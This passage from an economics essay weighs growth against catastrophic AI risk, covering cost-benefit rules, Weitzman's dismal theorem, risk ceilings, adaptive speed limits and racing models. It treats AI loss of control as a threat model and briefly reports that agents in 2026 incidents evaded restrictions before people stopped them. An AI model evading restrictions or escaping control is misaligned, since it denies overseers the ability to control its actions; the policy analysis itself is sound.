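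Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis. If a government treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for minute reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote it out. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley expect this to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as giving future generations overwhelming weight would, because the cheapest and most effective measures are already justified by the benefits to people alive today, and further measures add less. They would include future people only as far as citizens choose to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters from which survivors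 might rebuild civilisation.

### When safety costs lives

Besides costing money, some precautions would slow down AI and delay the medicines and growth it might bring. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk affect AI development itself, so a government cannot always choose its safety budget and its pace of development separately. Shulman and Thornley accept that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures.

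As with growth that prevents deaths from poverty, the lives lost must be subtracted from the lives saved. The American package would save no lives on balance if it delayed medical progress enough to cause about 18,000 extra deaths a year, though protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would not obviously cause such a delay. Jones used a different model in earlier work to study the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction.

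### A country that can do little alone

These examples concern the United States, which is rich and has most of the world's top AI supercomputing power. A hypothetical middle-income country has 100 million people and a GDP of $10,000 per person, and it trains no frontier models. If the world faces the same 1% risk and the country's best available measure would remove only a thousandth of it, that measure would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 (1% ÷ 1,000).

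People with lower incomes can pay less for safety. Studies that Lashkari cites suggest that the VSL differs by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% difference in income. At 1%, the VSL stays proportional to income, at about 120 times GDP per head, or $1.2 million here. The measure is then worth $12 per citizen and $1.2 billion to the whole country, or 0.12% of one year's GDP. At 0.5%, it is worth about $34 per citizen, which is still very little.

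Suppose the measure costs the country $5 billion and would prevent about 80,000 expected deaths worldwide, 1,000 of them among its own people. At $1.2 million per life, the domestic benefit is $1.2 billion, so by its own accounts the government should refuse. Even at that value per life, the worldwide benefit is about $96 billion, of which the country would receive an eightieth while paying the entire cost.

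Now suppose that 80 such countries make up the world and that each can remove a different thousandth of the risk for $5 billion. One country's accounts would look like this:

| What happens | Cost to the country | Benefit to its citizens | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $5 billion | $1.2 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| All 80 act | $5 billion | $96 billion | $91 billion |
| The other 79 act and it does not | $0 | $94.8 billion | $94.8 billion |

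Every country does far better if all of them act than if none do, but each saves $3.8 billion by staying out, whatever the others decide. Economists call this free-riding, and it can lead all 80 governments to do nothing even though none has miscalculated. An agreement changes the result if each country's contribution depends on the others' and cheating costs a country more than $3.8 billion. A development-first government that sensibly declined to act alone could still sign such an agreement out of self-interest.

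Shulman and Thornley make the same point about a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Spending on asteroid defence suggests that such coalitions do not form easily. Chevalier found that Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. A coalition on AI may be even harder to form, because a country that restricts its own developers could leave a larger market for rivals who take more risks.

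A country's influence over the risk matters as much as its income. If the United States alone could remove a tenth of the 1% risk, that would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about 12% of a year's GDP. Poorer countries also have reasons to act alone when the measures mostly protect their own people. Disease surveillance and backup power for hospitals mainly help the people who pay for them, and they are useful in ordinary emergencies too. But a measure can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of a limited budget. If clinics could save a life for $50,000, an invented figure, spending $1.2 billion on them would save 24,000 people.

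### What official guides require

Circular A-4, which dates from 2003, is the White House budget office's guide for US agencies that analyse the effects of regulations. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed amending it to improve the assessment of catastrophic risks. When the budget office consulted on a new draft the next year, LawAI (2023), a legal research organisation, asked it to state clearly that important effects include very unlikely catastrophes.

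The final Circular A-4, issued in November 2023, set a default discount rate of 2% and kept a recommendation to use a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Both provisions favour prevention. At 2%, the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package rises from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion. Counting foreigners matters far more, since the package would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, about 27 times the American number. But the government later rescinded the 2023 circular. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson found it odd that Circular A-94, a similar new guide to federal investments, had not been rescinded too.

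British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* to appraise spending and regulation. They must include the costs that arise when risks materialise, and describe important effects that they cannot price. They should also calculate "switching values", the points at which a change in an assumption would make an option bad value. This is a sensible way to handle a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows, and the 0.06 points at which the American package breaks even is one such value. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) confirms that a proposal may be acceptable even with a ratio of benefits to costs below one, if it has large benefits that officials cannot price.

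In the UK, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, including one percentage point for catastrophic and other systemic risks. According to a UK government policy paper, the reasoning is that a society facing severe shocks should consume more in the near term. This allowance makes sense for a new railway, which is worth less if disaster may strike before anyone uses it, but much less sense for a measure meant to prevent the disaster. The guidance reduces the effect by discounting lives and health at 1.5%.

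*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends lowering the standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. It would allow 1.5% for projects that act as social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness, because their benefits come when society is in most trouble. A benefit of £1 billion in ten years' time is worth £709 million today at 3.5% and £862 million at 1.5%. The change would help, but the discount rate matters less than the effectiveness of the measure for dangers expected within a decade or two. For irreversible harms, Freeman and Groom prefer "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known.

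The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, who are fewer than 1 in 100 of the people a global catastrophe could kill. A British appraisal of a costly measure against loss of control can therefore face the same free-rider problem as an appraisal in the middle-income country. The Green Book also leaves the choice of objectives to ministers, so if no minister asks for a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, officials may never have to estimate the value of one.

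## Decision rules when the probability is unknown

Officials can often decide without knowing a probability exactly. For instance, they can calculate a switching value, the probability at which a measure breaks even, as the British Treasury recommends. This works when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. For an extinction-level loss of control over AI, defensible estimates range twentyfold, from 0.005% to 0.1% a year, so a measure could look well worth its cost at the top of the range but wasteful at the bottom.

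The size of the harm may be just as uncertain. An engineered outbreak could kill a thousand people or a billion, so an analyst estimating expected deaths has to multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results. If the largest outbreaks make up most of the total, the estimate depends mostly on the cases with the least evidence.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that under some conditions this total has no limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". His main example was climate change, but the paper also lists pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" as possible disasters of similar size.

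The argument starts from the assumption that future living standards follow a bell curve with a known average but an unknown width. Economists have to estimate the width from limited data, so even when a narrow curve looks most likely, they cannot rule out a much wider one in which disasters are far more common. A careful forecast averages over all the widths that remain possible, and nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes comes from the wide curves. The forecast therefore has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rare only slowly as they become more severe. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

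Two forecasts can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes and very different ones for extreme outcomes. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability curve to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more was 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million under the thin-tailed curve.

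The next step concerns marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of consumption. Economists often assume that it equals

C^(−γ)

where C is consumption as a share of its normal level and γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth of normal values another dollar 100 times as much as before. At a hundredth of normal, the dollar is worth 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, its value rises without limit.

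To find what an extra dollar is worth on average, an analyst multiplies its value in each possible future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. In Weitzman's model, the dollar's value grows exponentially with the size of the shock, while the shock's probability shrinks only as a power of its size. For large enough shocks, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly all its income to make the worst futures slightly less bad.

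Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, offers a simpler example. In it, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of normal, a much larger loss than in standard climate models. The chance of exceeding T is e^(−T/2) with a thin tail and (1 + T)^(−4/3) with a fat one. Both curves give roughly a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. With γ at 2, Pindyck's formulas give the values below. The rows differ in the point at which a dollar is assumed to stop becoming more valuable.

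| A dollar stops gaining value when consumption falls to | Chance of a worse outcome, thin tail | Chance of a worse outcome, fat tail | Average value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Average value of an extra dollar, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 1.1% | 4.6% | $12.50 | $11.90 |
| 5% of normal | 0.007% | 1.8% | $13 | $20 |
| 1% of normal | Practically zero | 0.2% | $13 | $63 |
| 0.1% of normal | Practically zero | 0.01% | $13 | $298 |
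| It never stops | – | – | $13 | Infinite |

An analyst can ignore the most extreme outcomes and still get the right answer with the thin tail, but not with the fat tail, where outcomes with a combined probability of a small fraction of a percent account for most of the total.

### Replies to the theorem

Pindyck objects to the infinite average. Zero consumption usually means death, and people will pay a great deal, but not an infinite amount, to avoid it. If the value of a dollar has any upper limit, the average is finite even with a fat tail. The thin tail can even justify more spending than the fat tail, as in the first row of the table, because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Pindyck also points out that a small but significant probability and an affordable way to reduce the harm are enough to justify insurance against catastrophe, even without a fat tail.

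William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) illustrates what goes wrong when a dollar's value has no limit, using the example of a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and that $10 trillion would deflect. Under the theory, the world should pay whether the chance of a strike is one in a hundred or one in a number with a million zeros, although no real society behaves that way.

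The tail also has to be fat enough for the level of risk aversion, γ. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of normal shrinks in proportion to c^a, the average value of a dollar is infinite only when γ is at least a. Nordhaus estimated the exponent a from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all declines of at least 15% and about 2.3 for the 30 largest in a related sample. He took 3 as a round figure and concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than researchers normally observe. But his draft seems to mix up two versions of the exponent, and the threshold should be 3. Pindyck puts the usual range for γ at 1.5 to 4, so this evidence does not rule the theorem out. The evidence is also a weak guide to a global catastrophe, because most of these countries could still trade with others or receive aid.

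Nordhaus's point about policy seems more important. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not include the effects of any policy. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures. A planner needs to know how much a measure would change the tail, which is a separate question from how fat the tail is.

Weitzman had anticipated the objection about infinity, and the 2009 paper itself sets a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a number λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. It measures, in years of consumption per head, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. If γ is 2 and the probability of that end is q, the model implies that society would pay this share of a year's consumption to remove the risk:

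λq ÷ (1 + λq)

At a probability of 0.5%, the answer is 33% if λ is 100, roughly the figure for an ordinary human life, and 83% if λ is raised to 1,000 to allow for the loss of civilisation. At 0.05%, the bottom of the defensible range for AI over ten years, the answers fall to about 5% and 33%. Nobody can measure λ, so even with the infinity removed, the answer depends heavily on a guess. Weitzman thought that only strong prior knowledge limiting the total damage could solve this problem.

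Pindyck and Nordhaus show that Weitzman's theorem cannot justify unlimited spending, which Weitzman did not recommend. But Weitzman shows that a precise cost-benefit figure for a catastrophe can depend largely on how extreme an outcome the analyst chose to include. Nordhaus suggests a practical check. An engineer who plans for a once-in-a-century earthquake can repeat the analysis for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, then for a once-in-ten-thousand-years one. If the recommended distance between buildings and the fault soon settles down, the most extreme earthquakes are not driving the result. If it keeps growing, no single figure deserves much trust.

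The problem is slightly different for AI. The harm to people alive today is limited, because extinction is the worst that can happen to them. The difficulty is estimating the probability of extinction and deciding how much harm to add for future generations. The tail of the distribution of harm matters more directly for engineered pandemics, which could kill almost any number of people, up to everyone alive.

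### Why catastrophes compete with one another

Even with reliable probabilities, a government can go wrong by appraising catastrophes one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at the same future date unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and again at that date. With γ at 2, society would be willing to pay 40% to prevent either disaster while the other remained, so preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test.

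Welfare in this example is −1 ÷ (consumption today) − 1 ÷ (consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing one is best, though preventing both is still better than doing nothing. Once society has paid for the first project, it is poorer and would pay at most 33% of what remains for the second, which still costs 35%.

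The general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck convert the most that society would pay, w, into a welfare benefit B. When γ is 2, B equals 1 ÷ (1 − w) − 1. They convert the actual cost into K in the same way. A government that has already decided to prevent one catastrophe should prevent another only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

In the example, the left side is 1.24 and the right side is 1.67. Choosing the best project first and then the next best does not always work either. In another example, one project is the best choice if the government can afford only one, but the best overall plan is to carry out two others instead.

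They also apply the method to seven real threats, using figures they call rough. With γ at 2, the best plan prevents a "mega-virus", nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ at 4, it adds the climate catastrophe and drops bioterrorism and storms, even though each of the seven threats would be worth preventing on its own. The mega-virus stays in both plans because society would pay 16% to 31% of consumption to prevent it, and prevention costs only 2%.

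A poor state with many urgent needs therefore has a good reason to reject some precautions that look worthwhile in isolation. In Pindyck's extreme case, a society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of 12 catastrophes, but it cannot spend 120% of GDP to avoid them all. The same reasoning favours cheap measures with large benefits, which can pass even a stricter cost-benefit test, and measures that reduce several dangers at once, such as disease surveillance. The ministries responsible for health, energy and AI would have to compare their proposals together, because none can find the best combination alone.

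Other dangers can also make a precaution more valuable. In the two-disaster example, society would pay 33% to prevent one disaster if the other did not exist, but 40% if it did, because a poorer society suffers more from a further loss. A country's exposure to floods and epidemics is therefore not in itself a reason to care less about AI risks.

### Maximin

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a country can influence AI risk by itself and has three plans for the next ten years. The figures are invented and show gains and losses in years of national output.

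| Plan | If AI proves safe | If AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted growth | +1.00 | −50 |
| Growth with a few limits | +0.99 | −25 |
| A halt to advanced AI | 0 | 0 |

Maximin requires the halt, even if the probability of catastrophe is one in a trillion. A development-first government that followed it would have to give up its main aim whenever someone could describe a believable disaster. The rule also gives no clear guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. For example, a country that halts advanced AI might face a pandemic without a vaccine that AI would have helped to develop.

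The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for unusual choices, in which probabilities are unknown, the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes, and people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure. A poor country usually does not meet the last condition, because raising its income could save many lives.

An expected-value calculation is more useful here, even without an exact probability. In the table, limits do better than unrestricted growth if the chance of danger is above about 0.04%, and better than a halt if it is below about 3.8%. The whole defensible range for an extinction-level loss of control over ten years, 0.05% to 1%, lies between those thresholds. If the limits cost ten times as much, the lower threshold rises to about 0.4%, which is inside the range, so the planner again needs to know the probability. Cheap precautions are therefore easier to defend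 under deep uncertainty.

### Precaution against catastrophic harm

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the principle that governments should avoid any action that might be harmful. Inaction can be harmful too, so the principle would forbid every option. He proposes a narrower principle that governments should take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic, even if they cannot assign it a reliable probability. They should still consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

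Under this principle, a government would have to name the worst cases in its growth plan and pay somewhat more than the expected loss to prevent them, as a household does when it buys insurance. It would not have to stop every risky activity. The principle works without a precise probability, but applying it requires some way to separate serious dangers from imaginary ones.

Weitzman's comparison of climate change with genetically modified crops suggests that when a catastrophe has no known frequency, we can examine how it might happen. Countless mutations have already occurred in nature, which makes it unlikely that a gene chosen for farming would spread through wild plants and overwhelm them. There was no similar reassurance about an unprecedentedly fast rise in greenhouse gases. By this test, loss of control over AI deserves attention because the agents in the 2026 incidents evaded restrictions,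 although people stopped them.

The main weakness of Sunstein's principle is that it does not determine how much extra to pay. Two ministers could both accept it and disagree about whether to spend 0.01% of GDP or 5%. Weitzman described the dismal theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally.

### A hard constraint on risk

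A hard constraint resolves that dispute in advance. One version limits the probability of catastrophe, as the Dutch flood standard and proposed risk ceilings for AI companies do. Suppose a government allows no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an extinction-level loss of control, and defensible estimates for a project range from half that limit to ten times that limit. Officials who cannot agree on the probability will also disagree about whether the project complies, and the company will prefer the lowest estimate.

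Another version restricts specific activities. A government could forbid an AI agent from controlling a power grid unless human operators can disconnect it, or block the release of a model that gives novices substantial help with dangerous pathogens. Enforcing these rules requires inspecting the grid's controls and testing the model, but not estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Someone still has to judge which activities are dangerous enough to restrict, but officials do not have to repeat the argument for every project.

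Of these rules, a limit on activities fits most easily into a development-first strategy, but it works badly when set at the wrong level. A test that is too strict may block useful medical research, and one that is too weak may reassure people about a dangerous model. Companies that comply with a fixed limit also have no reason to reduce risk further, so a government would still need cost-benefit analysis to find cheap improvements beyond what the limit requires.

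### Keeping options open

A government can also favour choices it can reverse as it learns more. For a growth plan, this means introducing AI agents in stages, keeping manual controls working, and training people who can test frontier models. It also means extra caution about steps nobody can undo. Once a company publishes the files needed to run a model, for example, it cannot recall the copies.

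Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act. Weitzman and Pindyck both point out that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but that a country cannot recover what it has spent on cutting emissions if the danger turns out to be small. Similarly, a country that closes its AI laboratories may lose engineers who never come back. Keeping options open therefore favours precautions that a government can relax later and deployments that it can withdraw.

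Putting an exact value on an option requires probabilities, but a planner can often recognise a cheap option, such as backup power for hospitals, without them.

The rule fails if the warning comes too late. Weitzman worried that the climate responds so slowly that by the time people recognised a disaster, they would already be committed to it. An AI system might instead act faster than officials can meet. A shutdown switch is then of little use unless the government has already decided what will trigger its use.

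## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction risk

Setting a trigger in advance means deciding how much growth would justify a given risk. Economists have modeled that choice and reached very different answers. In one model, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of growth. In another, it should adopt a promising technology slowly even though nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from whether economists assume that a society that waits will learn about the danger, get better at controlling it, or just stay exposed for longer.

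### How much risk extra growth is worth

Before estimating how much to spend on AI safety, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the next year, studied a starker choice. An AI makes everyone richer for as long as it runs, but it might kill them all. Each year of use permanently raises consumption by a share g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

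δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. A permanent 1% rise in consumption therefore justifies at most a 1 in 600 chance of extinction (1% ÷ 6).

Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also carries a yearly risk of extinction. The comparison depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which starts at 6. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is equivalent to 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain, so people should not switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the loss is only 6%, so they should use it at first. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. They should stop when v reaches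 10, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and v reaches 10 after consumption grows by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.

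In a richer version of the model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, or for infinite consumption straight away.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
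| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little for people who are already fairly well off, but longer lives add a great deal. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. With a discount rate of 1%, the value placed on each future year then falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which makes the future as a whole a third more valuable (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). That gain offsets a 25% chance of losing the future (0.75 × 1.33 = 1), and faster growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

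These results depend on a choice between adopting AI as it is and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting until it does could be best. If the same AI would be much safer in five years, society should compare adopting it now with adopting it then. Some of the medical gains might also come from narrower systems that carry less risk.

The evidence on γ is mixed too. Jones's model implies that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a life by about 1.2% under log utility and 2.2% when γ is 2. The studies that Lashkari cites found an increase of at most 1%, which is closer to log utility, the case in which the model supports huge gambles. However, Pindyck's usual range for γ is higher. The 1-in-600 rule is more dependable, because Jones fits every version of the model to the same value of life today.

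Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to accept risk in exchange for growth. When γ is 2, people who consume half as much as Americans have a v of 2.5, so they would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for growth of 10%, while Americans would accept only 1.7%. This seems to support a development-first strategy in a poor country. But if the value of life rises in proportion to income, v is about 6 everywhere, and poor countries have no more reason than rich ones to take the risk. The people who might die would also include many who never agreed to the risk.

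### Why a more productive technology may deserve slower adoption

Jones's planner knows how large the risk is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a society that does not know whether a new technology is dangerous but learns more as time passes. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or adopt the new one. If the new one causes a disaster, some sectors will be unable to go back. The condition for adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's (2024) *Online Appendix* amounts to this:

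extra output this year > chance this year of an irreversible disaster × lifetime loss from it

Suppose the new technology would add $10 billion a year to a sector's output. There is a 0.4% chance each year of an irreversible disaster that costs $50 billion in its first year, and the damage then grows along with the technology's productivity. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected losses are:

- if productivity grows by 2% a year, 0.4% × $50 billion ÷ (5% − 2%) = $6.7 billion
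- if productivity grows by 4% a year, 0.4% × $50 billion ÷ (5% − 4%) = $20 billion

The sector should adopt the slower-growing technology now and delay the faster-growing one. These figures are invented, but they show why Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can call for slower adoption when the damage is large and proportional to productivity. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up over time. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too fast. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough.

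The paradox disappears if the damage does not grow with productivity. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If the dangers of AI agents appear only when millions of people use them, a country that waits will learn little unless other countries adopt them first. Still, the model strengthens the case for caution about irreversible steps. A growth-minded government could allow AI in retail quickly but introduce it into power grid control much more slowly.

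### When faster growth lowers total risk

Waiting can be dangerous in itself if the technology that already exists could cause a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build their case for speed on this point. They use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, then

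total hazard = the sum, over all levels of technology, of hazard rate × time spent at that level

chance of survival = e^(−total hazard)

Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. A society that takes 50 years to get through it has a 4.9% chance of catastrophe, and one that takes 25 years has a 2.5% chance. A society that stops halfway stays exposed indefinitely, so catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

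Faster technological progress helps only if the next stage is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can be, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In their fuller model, a planner chooses how much to give up as technology advances. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall towards zero quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. In one simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

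The result assumes that every relevant technology speeds up together, so that vaccines keep pace with engineered pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero, because the dangerous technology speeds up while protection improves only with the passage of time. Frontier AI may be closer to the counterexample, since companies can develop stronger models faster without speeding up legislation or safety research.

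The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new technology carries a fixed, one-time risk, developing it sooner does not change the total risk. But if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster development raises the risk. In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

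This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against a short delay. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, an extra year of delay adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it reduces later risk by more than that.

### A risk ceiling and a development deadline

How much safety an extra year could provide is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control. Running the current model creates "state hazard", which builds up with every month of use. Advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows, creates "step hazard". Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

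hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

A pause stops development of more capable models, but the current model stays in use. The pause therefore lowers total risk only if the safety research done during it removes more risk than the extra months of use add.

Gan then asks whether a government can promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard in any month, and the deadline limits how late any new capability may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

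The scenario begins when AI can do all of a software engineer's work and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Strict regulation would cut that risk to about 40%, and a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan says these inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan calculates from the drop to 40% that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured that effect either.

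The arithmetic is short:

- Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
- Safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling.
- With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes just over 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
- The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.

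(A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the chance of a catastrophe within the month is 94%.)

At the productivity Gan assumes, the safety research takes 17.2 months, which fits within the 30-month limit. At half that productivity, it would take 34.4 months, and no plan could keep both promises. The cut-off is 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the productivity Gan assumes. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the company spends everything on safety, which would leave nothing for developing the final model.

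In Gan's workable plan, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months before starting development. Its total computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Can a government promise both? | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
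|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 8% | 4.1% |

Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would reduce services over five years by only 13%, but customers would get none for the first 30 months. Few governments that want growth would find that easy to defend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a gentler option that shifts some computing power from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. This lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

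The 75% figure matters a great deal. If the risk at full speed were 5% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be only about twice the ceiling, and safety research could close the gap in just over three months. The ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to, since a hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is much lower only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that adopted a monthly ceiling would therefore be wise to limit the total risk as well.

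The most doubtful assumption is that safety methods developed on weaker models fully protect stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless during development, the plan requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. Enforcing the ceiling would also require a settled method of measuring risk, and Cotra finds that there isn't one.

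### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A government could instead limit how fast a company scales up its technology and revise the limit as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that learn about a technology's dangers partly by using it more and partly by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period based on the evidence so far. For example, the regulator might let an AI agent handle up to 1% of a bank's payments in the first quarter, and up to 5% in the next if nothing went wrong.

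Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows and however little it cares about harm. Because the company is always at least as keen to expand as society is, it probably has a good reason if it stays below the limit, such as a warning sign that the regulator has not seen. The regulator therefore needs to set only a maximum speed, not a minimum. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later, which is useful for a government that will be under pressure to waive its own rules.

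Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on harmful AI are inadequate because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what they believe. A better policy, they argue, is to decide whether a system needs a trial before release, and then to use the results to release or withdraw it.

An adaptive limit still requires the regulator to observe how far the technology has spread and to have some estimate of how dangerous it is. It seems better suited to deploying AI agents, where small failures give warning, than to training a model that might escape control the first time it runs.

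### Does restraint only hand the lead to a rival?

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often argue that if their country slows down, a rival will take the lead. Several recent models test this claim. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

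Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and s the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. What the firms do depends on the hazard rate:

- below (1 − s)(α − β), only racing can last
- between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, either racing or mutual restraint can last
- above (1 − s)α, restraint can last and permanent racing cannot

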